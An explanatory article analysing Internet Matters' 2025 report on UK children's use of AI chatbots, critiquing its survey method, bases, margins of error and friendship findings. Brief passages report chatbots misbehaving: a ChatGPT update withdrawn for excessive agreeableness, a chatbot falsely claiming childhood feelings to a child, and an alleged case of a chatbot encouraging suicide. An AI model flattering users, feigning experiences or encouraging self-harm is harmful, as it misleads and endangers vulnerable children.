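# Internet Matters' "Me, Myself and AI" report (July 2025): how the survey was done and what it found

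## What is the report, and how was the research done?

*Me, myself and AI* is a 56-page report on how children in the United Kingdom use AI chatbots, programs that hold a conversation by generating their own replies. Internet Matters, a not-for-profit organisation that advises parents on online safety, published it on 13 July 2025. Its best-known finding is that 35% of children who had used a chatbot said talking to one was like talking to a friend, though it is somewhat uncertain how many children that percentage is based on.

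Internet Matters had published a report on generative AI in education just over a year earlier. It produced "Me, Myself and AI" partly because most research on young people and generative AI dealt with the text and images the tools produce, and little dealt with children's conversations with chatbots. The law was another reason. The child-safety duties of the Online Safety Act 2023, the UK's main law on harmful online content, were due to take effect the same month the report came out. In April, a spokesperson for Ofcom, the regulator, had told Parliament that the Act covered chatbots in some circumstances but not necessarily all. Internet Matters used the report to ask the government for clear guidance on how the Act applies to chatbots, and for compulsory age checks on chatbots not built for children. It was therefore campaigning on the results of research it had designed, which is common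 among groups of this kind but is a reason to look closely at the method.

### Internet Matters and its funders

Four broadband companies, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, founded Internet Matters in 2014, after Prime Minister David Cameron challenged the industry to deal with the harm done by online pornography. In evidence to a House of Commons committee, Internet Matters (2018) said its business model was "predicated on industry collaboration". The BBC and Google joined in 2016, and later supporters included Facebook, Twitter and Huawei. When it gave this evidence, the organisation also had a government grant to pilot an online reporting tool in schools.

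Internet Matters had 18 partners by 2024/25, according to its impact report for that year, *Because children deserve a safe digital world* (2025). Some give support in kind (Sky provides free advertising space), and some support particular studies. Roblox supported a study of neurodivergent young people and online games, and TikTok supported one on authenticity and belonging online. The covers of both studies credit the company that supported them, but the cover of *Me, Myself and AI* has no such credit.

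Internet Matters tested chatbots made by OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI for the report. None of these companies is among the ten partners whose work the impact report describes. Those ten are the four founders (Virgin Media is now Virgin Media O2), Roblox, Tesco Mobile, TikTok, Electronic Arts, Samsung and Three. The organisation's website also names Bark, Qustodio and Verifymy under *Our partners and supporters*. These names don't make up the full list of 18, so a link with one of the three chatbot makers is possible but unconfirmed.

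The researchers did not test competing chatbots from two companies with ties to Internet Matters, Google and Meta. Google makes Gemini, and Meta, which the Internet Matters site describes as a corporate partner, has put an AI assistant into Instagram and WhatsApp. Gemini is the more noticeable omission because slightly more of the surveyed children had used it than had used Snap's chatbot. One innocent explanation is that Internet Matters wanted one chatbot of each type, and ChatGPT is the same type as Gemini.

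### Types of chatbot

The chatbots in the report run on large language models, systems that learn patterns from huge amounts of text. Unlike older chatbots, which pick from answers a developer wrote in advance, they can compose a new reply to almost anything a user types. Internet Matters sorts them into three types.

A general, standalone chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot, has its own website or app and no single purpose. An embedded chatbot sits inside a service people already use for something else. Snapchat's My AI appears in the app like another friend, and for many users it is pinned to the top of the list of chats, so a child can come across it without looking for a chatbot. A companion chatbot is designed to act as a friend, partner or character. Replika lets users choose an avatar, a voice and a personality, and Character.AI lets them make their own chatbots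 modelled on fictional or real people.

These categories overlap because "embedded" refers to where a chatbot is found and "companion" to what it is for. A child can also treat a general chatbot as a confidant, whatever its developer intended. Largely for this reason, Internet Matters asked children why they used chatbots as well as which ones.

### The Pulse survey

The report's main percentages come from Pulse, a survey that Internet Matters runs twice a year. The April and May 2025 wave surveyed 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 and 2,000 parents of children aged 3 to 17. It covered many aspects of online life, including chatbots. Some of the parents had only children under 9, who were too young for the children's survey, so a difference between parents' and children's answers does not necessarily mean that members of the same family disagree.

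The survey listed chatbots by name and asked how familiar the child was with each. Anyone who picked "I've used this before" for at least one counts as a user, even a child who had tried ChatGPT only once. But the nine products in the published results do not include Meta's assistant, so a child who had used only that one would apparently count as a non-user.

"Me, Myself and AI" does not name the polling firm that ran its survey in spring 2025. Internet Matters' page on Pulse names Opinium Research as the pollster for the wave of 24 October to 13 November 2025, and a later version of the page names Opinium for April and May 2026. In its response to a government consultation on children's lives online, Internet Matters (2026) wrote that all the survey evidence it cited, including this report's, came from registered polling companies "including Opinium Research and BMG Research". Opinium is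 the most likely candidate, but no public statement confirms it.

Internet Matters calls the sample representative. Pollsters usually achieve this by setting quotas (a fixed number of 12-year-old girls, for example) and then weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. The report's account of its method does not cover recruitment, quotas or weights. Internet Matters has made such details available for other work, including a survey that BMG carried out in September and October 2025. EMARKETER's *Safety of Select Online Environments According to UK Parents, Oct 2025* (2026) records that 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents answered that survey online, that the quotas followed official population estimates by age, with equal numbers of boys and girls, and that the answers were weighted by age, gender, region and deprivation.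 Pulse may well follow a similar procedure, but readers have no way to check.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Much of the concern in the report is about vulnerable children, and the word has a particular meaning there. It covers a child who meets at least one of three conditions:

- the child has an Education, Health and Care Plan, a legal document in which a local authority in England sets out the support that a child with special educational needs must receive;
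- the child receives special educational needs support, the help that schools give to pupils without such a plan;
- the child has a physical or mental health condition that requires professional help.

Internet Matters acknowledges that there are other understandings of the term and uses this one for the report. The definition is based on needs that a school, a council or a health professional could recognise. It leaves out children in care, children in poverty, young carers and children living with violence at home, unless they also have one of the listed needs. It may also miss children whose difficulties nobody has yet picked up. The category is still broad. It includes both a teenager with well-managed diabetes and a teenager in treatment for severe depression, and there is little reason to expect the two to use chatbots in the same way.

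In the spring 2025 survey, 188 of the 1,000 children (19%) met the definition. Internet Matters also runs a separate yearly survey, the Digital Wellbeing Index, which uses a very similar definition. There, 246 of the 1,039 children it classified (24%) had such needs in 2024, and 421 of 1,261 (33%) did a year later. The true share of British children with these needs is unlikely to have risen that fast. The surveys probably reached different kinds of families, or families answered the questions differently, and either would affect any comparison between vulnerable children and the rest. By 2026 the organisation was using the phrase "children with additional needs", which describes the group better.

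### Focus groups, chatbot tests and interviews

In June 2025 the researchers held four one-hour focus groups with 27 children aged 13 to 17. The groups were mixed by gender and divided by age so that the younger teenagers could speak freely. They discussed which chatbots they used and why, how accurate and safe they thought the answers were, and what schools should teach. All the participants used chatbots regularly, so the report has no quotations from teenagers who had tried a chatbot and given it up. It also has none from children under 13, who are represented only in the survey percentages.

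The chatbot tests were a separate exercise in which Internet Matters staff posed as two fictional children, a 12-year-old boy (who claimed to be 14 to pass the usual minimum age of 13) and a 15-year-old girl. Each had a new email address, new chatbot accounts and a wiped, refurbished phone, so that no earlier browsing could influence the replies. Over 17 days the researchers talked daily with ChatGPT, My AI and Character.AI. They used partly scripted prompts suited to each child's age, school year and supposed interests, and drew the topics from earlier research with children, the school curriculum in England and a child counsellor's advice. They also used the Online Safety Act's categories of harmful content to see how the chatbots responded to material of varying severity.

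Tests like these can show that a chatbot is able to give a 15-year-old a bad answer, as happened more than once, but two accounts are too few to show how often it happens. The products also changed during the research. Internet Matters counted at least seven updates to ChatGPT, including one in April 2025 that OpenAI withdrew within days because it had made the chatbot too ready to agree with users.

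The remaining parts of the research were a literature review and four interviews in June with experts from the AI sector. The interviews informed the recommendations but not the figures on what children do.

### Bases and margins of error

The percentages in the report have different bases, meaning the groups they are percentages of. For example, Internet Matters writes that 23% of children who use chatbots have asked one for advice. The base is the 638 children who use chatbots, so the figure represents about 147 children, or 15% of all the children surveyed. The table gives the most important bases.

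| Group | Children | Margin of error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All children surveyed | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| Children who had used a listed chatbot | 638 | 3.9 points |
| Children aged 9 to 12 | 394 | 4.9 points |
| Vulnerable children | 188 | 7.1 points |
| Vulnerable children who had used a listed chatbot | 133 | 8.5 points |

The margin of error is the range around a percentage that chance in drawing the sample could explain. The usual formula, for 95% confidence, is

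1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the base. The square root gives the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary from one random sample to another. About 95% of such samples would land within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For 1,000 children and a result of 50%, p(1−p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, the square root of that is 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. The margin is widest at 50% and narrows towards 0% and 100%. For the 35% in the friendship finding it is 3.7 points if all 638 users answered the question, which gives a range of roughly 31% to 39%.

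The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes a sample four times as large. The figures for vulnerable users are much less precise than the rest because there were only 133 of them. Comparisons between groups are less precise still, since both figures are uncertain. For results near 50%, a difference between the vulnerable users and the other 505 has to exceed about 9.6 points to be hard to explain by chance.

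The margins in the table assume a random sample, in which every child in the country has a known chance of selection. Polls of this kind usually use online panels, which are not random samples because people choose to sign up, and children normally take part through a parent who has joined. Quotas and weights can correct the balance of ages or regions, but they do much less to correct for unmeasured traits. One such trait, a family's comfort with new technology, could matter a good deal in a survey about chatbots. If Pulse draws on a panel, the margins are best read as minimums.

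The number of children in each age group allows a rough check of the sample. Children aged 9 to 12 make up four of the nine year groups surveyed, so if the year groups were equal in size, there would be about 444 of these children rather than 394. Unless weighting corrected this, the sample leans slightly towards teenagers, who use chatbots more. This would change the overall rate of use by only about half a percentage point, but a similar imbalance in family income or enthusiasm for technology would not show in the published numbers. The report's appendix lists limitations of the chatbot tests but none of the survey, although the headline percentages come from the survey.

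## How many children used chatbots, and what did they use them for?

In spring 2025, 64% of the 1,000 children in the Pulse survey had used at least one of the nine chatbots on Internet Matters' list. ChatGPT was the most widely used (43%), followed by Google's Gemini (32%), Snapchat's My AI (31%) and Microsoft's Copilot (20%). Far fewer children had used the companion chatbots Character.AI (8%) and Replika (2%). The other three were DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot (8%), Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web (5%), and Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X (5%). The nine percentages add up to 154, so children who had used any of these chatbots had tried about 2.4 of them on average.

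### Use by age

Children aged 9 to 11 were less likely to have used a chatbot (53%) than those aged 15 to 17 (67%).

Most of this rise seems to happen before the teenage years. Of the 394 children aged 9 to 12, 58% (about 229) had used a chatbot. That leaves about 409 users among the 606 children aged 13 to 17, which is again 67%. Use therefore appears to level off by about 13, and most of the increase probably comes around the start of secondary school. This is only an estimate, because Internet Matters gives no figures for single years of age.

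The 58% figure attracted attention because most chatbot services set a minimum age of 13, and some have set it higher. *Artificially Intelligent?* (Bissoondath, 2024), Internet Matters' earlier report on AI in education, listed a minimum age of 18 for both Gemini and Replika. The younger children had used much the same products as everyone else: 39% had used ChatGPT, 31% Gemini, 25% My AI and 9% Character.AI.

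A ten-year-old who once typed a question into ChatGPT on a parent's phone would count as a user, and so would one who had lied about their age to open an account. The published results do not separate the two, so fewer than 58% of these children may have had accounts they were too young to hold.

### How often children used them

The 64% includes children who had tried a chatbot only once, so it doesn't measure regular use. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that 67% of children use chatbots regularly, but the report's only 67% figure for chatbot use is the share of 15- to 17-year-olds who had ever used one.

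Internet Matters' own wording made this mistake easier. One passage of the report describes 64% of children as "using AI chatbots", in the present tense. At the launch webinar, Katie Freeman-Tayler, the head of policy and research, said many of the users were using them "daily or weekly". The transcript is on the report's web page, *Me, Myself and AI research*.

The report's figure for weekly chatbot use differs between two versions of the PDF from Internet Matters, both dated July 2025. It is eight in ten users in one version and "six in ten (64%)" in the other.

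The lower figure is probably the corrected one. The version with the eight-in-ten figure has a leftover editing instruction in a footnote, to add a hyperlink, and a grammatical mistake in its summary. The other version has neither, which suggests that an editor cleaned up the text and changed the number at the same time. The summary on the web page doesn't mention weekly use, so it can't be used to check either figure.

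The lower figure, 64% of users, may also be wrong. It is identical to the share of all children who had ever used a chatbot, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Neither version has a chart of the weekly results, which would normally show the question and who was asked it. If 64% of the 638 users is right, about 408 children used a chatbot weekly, or 41% of everyone surveyed. If eight in ten users is right, the share is 51%. Either way, weekly use was common but well below the 64% in the headlines.

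### Did ChatGPT use nearly double?

Internet Matters writes that ChatGPT use among children almost doubled in 18 months, from 23% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. The earlier figure comes from the November 2023 wave of the same survey, which Bissoondath reported. In that wave, 742 children aged 11 to 17 were asked about AI tools, whereas the 2025 figure covers all 1,000 children aged 9 to 17. The question also changed, from "Have you ever used the following?" to one about how familiar children were with each product.

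| Product | November 2023, ages 11 to 17 | Spring 2025, ages 9 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Any product on the list | 44% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 23% | 43% |
| My AI | 23% | 31% |
| Bing Chat (2023) or Copilot (2025) | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini | 9% | 32% |
| Replika | 5% | 2% |

The rise was larger than it looks because the 2025 figure includes children aged 9 and 10, who use chatbots less, and the 2023 figure does not. Excluding 9- to 12-year-olds, about 46% of children in the 2025 results used ChatGPT, so the share for ages 11 to 17 was probably around 45%, almost exactly double the 2023 figure.

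The effect of the new question is harder to judge. Both versions count a child who has tried ChatGPT once, so they measure roughly the same thing, but changing the format can shift the results by a few percentage points. Chance could also shift them by about four points in either direction. These effects are far too small to explain a 20-point increase.

It is also unclear which children the 2023 percentages are based on. In Bissoondath's chart, they are percentages of all children aged 11 to 17, but in the text, the 23% for My AI is a share of children who were aware of generative AI. If the text is right and the same base applies to ChatGPT, use among all children in 2023 was below 23% and the increase was even steeper.

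The doubling was in children's use of ChatGPT, not of chatbots in general. The Decoder's *Vulnerable kids are nearly three times more likely to use companion AI* extended it to "services like ChatGPT", but use of Gemini more than tripled, while use of My AI grew by about a third. The share of children who had used any tool on the survey's list rose from 44% to 64%, an increase of less than half, and the 2023 list included two image generators as well as chatbots.

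The 2023 survey also found that ChatGPT use ranged from 11% of children in households with less than £10,000 a year to 45% in those with £80,000 or more. *Me, myself and AI* gives no breakdown by income, so it is unclear whether poorer children have caught up or the growth came mainly from better-off families.

### Schoolwork and finding things out

Internet Matters asked the 638 users why they had wanted to chat with a chatbot and let them choose more than one reason. The most common reason was help with schoolwork or homework (42%), followed by finding information or learning about something (40%), curiosity (40%), fun or escapism (24%), seeking advice (23%) and "just chatting" (18%). Very few chose friendship or emotional help. A 17-year-old girl described having fun with her friends by putting their names into ChatGPT, asking for a story set in a reality television show, and reading it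 out to one another.

Among users aged 15 to 17, 47% had used a chatbot for schoolwork. This is only slightly higher than the 42% for all users, even though the older group includes children preparing for GCSEs and A-levels. On its web page, Internet Matters leaves out the age range and says that "nearly half" of children using chatbots use them for schoolwork, which slightly overstates the 42%.

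In the focus groups, a 17-year-old girl said she practised Spanish with a chatbot because nobody at home spoke the language or could correct her. A 17-year-old boy said revision would take him three or four times as long without a chatbot. A 15-year-old girl had used Magic School, an educational tool, to work out the structure of a story for her exams.

Some teenagers said their school had pointed them to a specialised chatbot, but several found its answers less detailed or less helpful than those of general chatbots and went back to products such as ChatGPT.

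In all these examples, the child does some of the work. The survey can't show how typical they are, because the published list of reasons has only one option for schoolwork, which covers both asking for an explanation and handing in an essay the chatbot wrote. Teachers would probably most want to know how common each of these is. The 2023 survey did separate them, and Bissoondath found that 36% of ChatGPT users had used it to help with schoolwork and 24% to do the work for them.

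The other findings on learning are also hard to interpret. Of users aged 13 to 17, 69% said they had learned something new from a chatbot. This is encouraging, but learning a single fact would be enough to say yes, and the children judged for themselves whether what they had learned was true.

More than half of users (58%) thought that using a chatbot was better than searching for themselves. Internet Matters takes this as a sign of growing reliance, and one 17-year-old girl in the focus groups could not remember when she had last typed a question into Google. But a single survey cannot show growth, and "better" could mean quicker, easier to understand or more accurate. A child who prefers a chatbot because it is quick may still check the answer when it matters.

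The focus groups suggest that some children do not check chatbots' answers much. Teenagers readily gave examples of chatbot mistakes, such as miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry" and getting the calories in a McDonald's meal wrong. Yet a 14-year-old boy said that inaccurate answers did not change how he used chatbots very much. On the larger concern that relying on chatbots weakens children's thinking, the report cites outside research, including an MIT Media Lab study that found low brain engagement among ChatGPT users. Internet Matters' own survey and focus groups did not test what children could do with or without a chatbot.

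### Advice, and how far children trusted it

The 23% of users who had sought advice from a chatbot asked about very different things. In the focus groups, a 15-year-old girl said she asked Replika how to wear her hair to school the next day. A 14-year-old boy wanted help wording a kind message to a friend. A 17-year-old boy asked how to cope with exam stress, and the chatbot suggested breathing exercises, drinking water and going for walks. A 17-year-old girl turned to ChatGPT when she didn't know how to handle a situation and didn't want to bother anyone else.

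Internet Matters also says in its summary that children consult chatbots about mental health and sex. Freeman-Tayler said at the webinar that some children had given mental health examples. There is less evidence about sex, because none of the published quotations mentions it and adult researchers using test accounts started the conversations about sex that the report describes. Teenagers may well ask chatbots such questions and may be reluctant to say so in a group. But the survey did not break advice down by topic, so the 23% figure does not show how many children ask about anything more serious than clothes or hair.

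About half of the children who used chatbots (51%) were confident that the advice they got was true. When asked about following that advice, 40% had no concerns and 36% were unsure whether they should be concerned, which leaves about a quarter who did have concerns.

These figures cover all chatbot users, whether or not they had ever sought advice. Forty per cent of the 638 users is about 255 children, well over the 147 or so who gave advice as a reason for using a chatbot. Many were therefore either describing what they expected to feel or counting ordinary answers, such as help with homework, as advice. The report does not give separate results for the advice-seekers, which would be more useful because they were the ones who could act on what a chatbot told them.

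It also matters what kind of advice a child had in mind, because having no concerns about a chatbot's view is reasonable for hairstyles but not for dieting. The survey did not ask about the two separately. The report also does not compare trust in chatbots with trust in friends, parents or search engines, although one 16-year-old girl said she trusted a chatbot more than something on Google. Another said she had only ever gone along with what it said. Parents and teachers may find it most useful to know about the 36% who were unsure, because these children had not yet made up their minds.

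### Later surveys

Surveys since spring 2025 have mostly found somewhat higher use, but they covered different ages and asked different questions, so it is hard to say how much has changed. The closest comparison is the autumn 2025 wave of Internet Matters' Digital Wellbeing Index, reported in *Children's Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026). Of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16, 68% used at least one AI app or platform, with 53% using ChatGPT, 29% Meta AI, 24% Gemini and 12% Grok.

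ChatGPT's figure was ten points higher than in Pulse a few months earlier, even though the autumn survey left out 17-year-olds. Gemini's was eight points lower. The more likely reason is that the autumn survey reported what children use, while Pulse recorded what they had ever tried, not that a quarter of Gemini's young users had stopped using it. Meta AI came second in the autumn survey, so its absence from Pulse's published list may have lowered the 64% figure.

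The autumn 2025 wave of Pulse would give a better comparison, but Internet Matters was still using the spring 2025 figures for children's chatbot use when it responded to the government's consultation in May 2026. In that response, it says it does not publish all of its Pulse data.

Research outside the UK points to similar levels of use. EU Kids Online, a network of researchers who study children's internet use, surveyed more than 25,000 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries for a report released in February 2026. About seven in ten used some form of generative AI, according to LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026). That includes chatbots as well as tools that make pictures or summarise search results. The researchers found that children often do not consciously choose to use AI, because it is already built into the platforms they visit. If so,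 any survey that asks children which products they have used will miss some of their AI use.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported a higher figure in *Talking to machines*. It surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 and found that 78% had used an AI assistant and 8% an AI companion. Among children who had used either, 20% did so at least once a day.

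## Did children see chatbots as friends, and did vulnerable children do so more?

Among children who had used a chatbot, 35% agreed that talking to one is like talking to a friend. Fifteen percent agreed that they would rather talk to a chatbot than a real person, and 12% agreed that they used chatbots because they had no one else to speak to. But when Internet Matters asked them why they had wanted to chat with a chatbot, only 6% chose "I wanted a friend" and 3% chose emotional help or therapy.

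If all 638 chatbot users answered both questions, about 223 of them (22% of all the children surveyed) found a chatbot to be like a friend, and about 38 (4%) had wanted a friend.

### Why the two questions gave such different answers

Children who agree that using a chatbot is "like talking to a friend" may only be describing its tone, since chatbots reply informally and refer back to what the user has already written. A boy who uses ChatGPT for chemistry help and finds it chatty could honestly agree with the statement but have no reason to say he wanted a friend.

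The form of the question also matters, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey offers them, a habit researchers call acquiescence. Internet Matters asked children how far they agreed, but its published figures combine all who agreed, whether slightly or strongly. Picking a reason from a list takes a more definite decision, even though children could pick more than one.

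Two of the statements also don't specify the situation. A child who would rather ask a chatbot about something embarrassing, or about fractions, may prefer people for everything else. A child with no one else to speak to may have no friends, or may be awake when their friends are all asleep. One 14-year-old boy in the focus groups liked being able to turn to a chatbot when "everyone's offline or everyone's out".

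The 35% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many users find chatbots friendly to talk to, but the 6% and the 12% are better estimates of how many use them because they lack company.

### How vulnerable children compared with others

"Me, Myself and AI" defines vulnerable children as those with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional help. Their figures were higher than other children's on every measure of companionship in the report.

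| Measure | Vulnerable children | Other children | Gap in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used any listed chatbot | 71% | 62% | 9 (2 to 16) |
| Had used Character.AI | 17% | 6% | 11 (5 to 17) |
| Used a chatbot because they wanted a friend | 16% | 4% | 12 (6 to 18) |
| Talking to a chatbot is like talking to a friend | 50% | 31% | 19 (10 to 28) |
| Talking to a chatbot makes me feel happy | 53% | 33% | 20 (11 to 29) |
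| Would rather talk to a chatbot than a real person | 26% | 12% | 14 (6 to 22) |
| Use chatbots because they have no one else to speak to | 23% | 9% | 14 (6 to 22) |

The first two rows compare 188 vulnerable children with 812 others. The other rows cover only chatbot users, and their ranges are based on an assumed 133 vulnerable users and 499 others. Internet Matters does not publish ranges for the gaps between the groups, but they can be calculated from its percentages and sample sizes.

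The friendship statement shows how the calculation works. Both percentages are uncertain, so the margin for the gap has to include both groups:

1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

The gap between vulnerable users and the others is 19 points, with a 95% margin of error of 9.4 points, so the range runs from about 10 to 28 points. To get the margin, we first calculate the variance of each group's percentage, which is 0.50 × 0.50 / 133 = 0.00188 for vulnerable users and 0.31 × 0.69 / 499 = 0.00043 for the others. The sum is 0.00231, its square root is 0.048, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.094. Most of the uncertainty comes from the vulnerable users because their group is smaller.

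None of the ranges in the table includes zero, so none of the gaps is likely to be due to chance. The size of each gap is much less certain. The ranges assume random samples, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

About 21 of the 133 vulnerable children who used chatbots (16%) said they did so because they wanted a friend, as did about 20 of the 499 other users (4%). Internet Matters writes that vulnerable children were four times more likely to give this reason, but with so few children giving it, the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to seven. In the report's summary, Internet Matters also writes that one in six vulnerable children used chatbots because they wanted a friend, without specifying that this is a share of users. Among all 188 vulnerable children surveyed, the share is 11%, or about one in nine.

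Vulnerable users were also more likely to have no concerns about following a chatbot's advice (50%, against 40% of all users). The 40% includes vulnerable users, so the figure for the others must be about 37%, a gap of roughly 13 points, with a range of about 3 to 22.

The two groups differed less in their other reasons for using chatbots. Vulnerable users more often chose fun or escapism (33% against 22%), just chatting (24% against 17%) and emotional help (7% against 2%), and less often chose schoolwork (36% against 44%). Chance could explain the differences for chatting and schoolwork, and the figures for emotional help represent only about nine children in one group and ten in the other. Both groups were about equally likely to choose curiosity, finding information and seeking advice.

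### The doubtful base of the friendship figures

The chart of friendship answers gives its base as 188 vulnerable and 802 other children "who have used at least one chatbot". That cannot be right, because those figures add up to 990 of the 1,000 children surveyed, and the report gives a total of 638 users. A chart a page earlier, on reasons for use, gives a base of 133 vulnerable and 499 other users.

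The 188 are all the vulnerable children in the survey, whether or not they had used a chatbot. The 802 seem to be all the other children surveyed except ten, who were perhaps left out because their families did not answer the questions about needs and health. If six of those ten had used chatbots, that would also explain why 133 and 499 add up to 632 and not 638.

Either Internet Matters asked only users these questions and printed the wrong numbers under the chart, or it asked every child and wrongly described them as users. The overall result of 35% fits both explanations. Combining 50% of 133 users with 31% of 499 users gives 35.0%, and combining 50% of 188 children with 31% of 802 children gives 34.6%, which also rounds to 35%. The overall figures for the statements about preferring a chatbot and having no one else fit both explanations too.

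The first possibility is more likely. The text repeatedly describes these children as users, and it would be odd to ask a child who has never used a chatbot whether they use one because they have no one else. The gap between the groups remains either way. With the larger base, its range for the friendship statement is about 11 to 27 points. The number of children who agreed does depend on the base, and is about 221 with the smaller one and 343 with the larger.

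### Were vulnerable children drawn to companion chatbots?

Internet Matters writes that vulnerable children were nearly three times as likely as other children to use companion-style chatbots such as Character.AI or Replika. The percentages it gives, 17% and 6%, are for Character.AI alone. The figures for Replika are 6% and 1%, and the report does not include the share of children who had used at least one of the two.

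The Decoder went further, stating in its headline that vulnerable children were nearly three times more likely to use companion chatbots "for friendship". The survey question behind the figure asked only which chatbots children had used. Some people use Character.AI for games and stories, and a 14-year-old boy in the focus groups said its chatbots gave him something to do at the end of the day.

Vulnerable children were also more likely to have used chatbots that aren't marketed as companions. Of these children, 15% had used DeepSeek, compared with 6% of other children; the figures were 10% and 4% for Perplexity, and 9% and 4% for Grok. The ratio for DeepSeek and Perplexity, two and a half to one, is close to that for Character.AI. Vulnerable children were more likely to have used each of the nine products, and those who used chatbots had tried about 2.9 of them on average, compared with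 2.2 for other users.

This makes it harder to treat the Character.AI figure as a sign of loneliness. Vulnerable children may simply try more apps or spend more time online, and some may have ticked more boxes on a long list. The answers about wanting a friend and having no one else are better evidence because they are directly about companionship.

### Other explanations for the gaps

The report gives no sign that Internet Matters adjusted the comparisons for age or family income. If the vulnerable children were older on average, for example, some of the gap in use would come from age.

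Age could explain only part of that gap, however. About 67% of children aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of those aged 9 to 12. At those rates, the gap would have been about five points even if all 188 vulnerable children had been teenagers, but the actual gap was nine. The report does not break down the friendship answers by age, so they cannot be checked in the same way.

Income could have the opposite effect. In 2023, ChatGPT use was higher among children in better-off households. If vulnerable children more often live in poorer households, comparing families with similar incomes might widen the gap in use between vulnerable children and others.

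Even a comparison that adjusted well for other differences between the children would not show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Lonely children may turn to chatbots, children who spend their evenings with chatbots may see less of their friends, or both. A third factor, such as long absences from school through illness, could also cause both loneliness and chatbot use. Researchers would have to follow the same children over time to separate these explanations, and Internet Matters calls for long-term research.

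Internet Matters has sometimes made claims about vulnerable children that go beyond its data. Katie Freeman-Tayler, its head of policy and research, told The Independent, in *My child says an AI chatbot is their friend* (2026), that vulnerable children "may not have strong offline relationships or a trusted adult in their life". That may be true of some, but children counted as vulnerable because of a care plan or a health condition, regardless of their friendships. She also said they were more likely to find a chatbot like a real person, but the statement in the survey was about a friend.

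### The case for concern, and the benefits

Internet Matters argues that a chatbot can give the illusion of a relationship even though its replies are based only on what the child has typed. A friend or teacher might notice that a child has stopped eating lunch or has described only one side of an argument. Without this context, a chatbot may side with the child when it shouldn't. Training adds to the problem because it often rewards replies that users find agreeable.

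The report infers from this that children might spend more time online, follow bad advice, see harmful material or stop asking people for help. It says the risks are greater for vulnerable children, who more often look for companionship from chatbots and who experienced more harm online in Internet Matters' earlier research. It also mentions a Florida mother's 2024 lawsuit, which alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged her teenage son to take his own life.

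The report's chatbot tests produced two examples of simulated feeling. After a researcher posing as a child discussed restrictive eating with a Character.AI chatbot, it sent an unprompted message the next day asking how the child was. In a conversation about trouble with parents, another chatbot wrote "I remember feeling so trapped at your age," a false claim that a child in distress might not stop to question.

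Some of the other evidence is weaker. The report treats children's use of "he" or "she" for chatbots as a sign of blurred boundaries, but its example is a 17-year-old girl who couldn't remember the name of Samsung's voice assistant ("I don't remember what her name is"). Adults also call satnavs "he" or "she". The report also says that children's use of chatbots for companionship is growing, but gives no earlier figure. Use of Replika, the only companion chatbot listed in both the 2023 and 2025 surveys, fell from 5% to 2%, although the age ranges differed.

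Internet Matters also sees benefits. A chatbot is available at any hour and does not judge, which may help a child who feels awkward asking an adult or has few people to ask. Internet Matters says that personal touches like the follow-up message can make children feel understood, but it also considers these touches a reason for worry.

In the focus groups, one 14-year-old boy was content to socialise with something artificial, "because not everything has to be exactly real". Another comment, also from a 14-year-old boy, was that talking to chatbots was not a game to him, because they could sometimes feel like a real person and a friend. The report identifies speakers only by age and gender, so we can't tell whether any of these comments came from a vulnerable child. Almost all the evidence about vulnerable children comes from the survey.

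### Friendship in later surveys

Later research supports the idea that the form of the question has a large effect. A poll for Vodafone, which The Independent reported in February 2026, covered 2,000 children aged 11 to 16 and their parents. Of the children who had used a chatbot, 31% agreed that they would describe it as like a friend. This is close to the 35% in the Internet Matters survey, and the difference could be due to chance. The poll also found that 24% had asked a chatbot for advice on difficult situations and that 17% felt safer speaking to one than to a person.

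Ofcom found a much lower figure when it asked about reasons for use. The opening summary of its release of 24 November 2026, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, says that both children and adults are turning to chatbots for companionship. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), a fuller account by the Irish online-safety group Children of the Digital Age, says that Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Of the children who went online, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

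The two accounts differ on which ages the 81% covers. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives it as the share of 11- to 17-year-olds, which would leave out 8- to 10-year-olds. Both accounts give the 9% for users aged 8 to 17. If the 81% also covers ages 8 to 17, about 7% of children who go online had used a chatbot for company in the previous six months.

In May, Ofcom (2026) had reported that 11% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", and that 56% used AI at all. If both percentages cover all children, about a fifth of those who used AI had used it in this way, twice the share in November. The use of AI for companionship is unlikely to have halved in six months while chatbot use was high. The difference may come from the questions, which were worded differently, and the May question was about AI in general.

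The regulator published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), with its November figures. According to Children of the Digital Age, the paper considers how relationships with chatbots develop over many conversations, including cases where no single reply breaks a rule. The group warns against treating the 9% as a measure of harm. It points out that a child can enjoy a fictional conversation without becoming attached, and that a child who asks for personal advice may not think of it as companionship.

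The Australian survey by eSafety also found that few children used chatbots because they wanted a friend or needed someone to talk to. In that survey, 8% of children had used a companion chatbot. Of all the children who had used an assistant or a companion, about 5% had wanted a friend and about 6% had needed someone to talk to, while 17% had used a chatbot to hang out or chat about their interests, "a bit like a friend". Together, the surveys suggest that around a third of young users agree that a chatbot is like a friend, but that closer to one in twenty say they used one because they wanted a friend.

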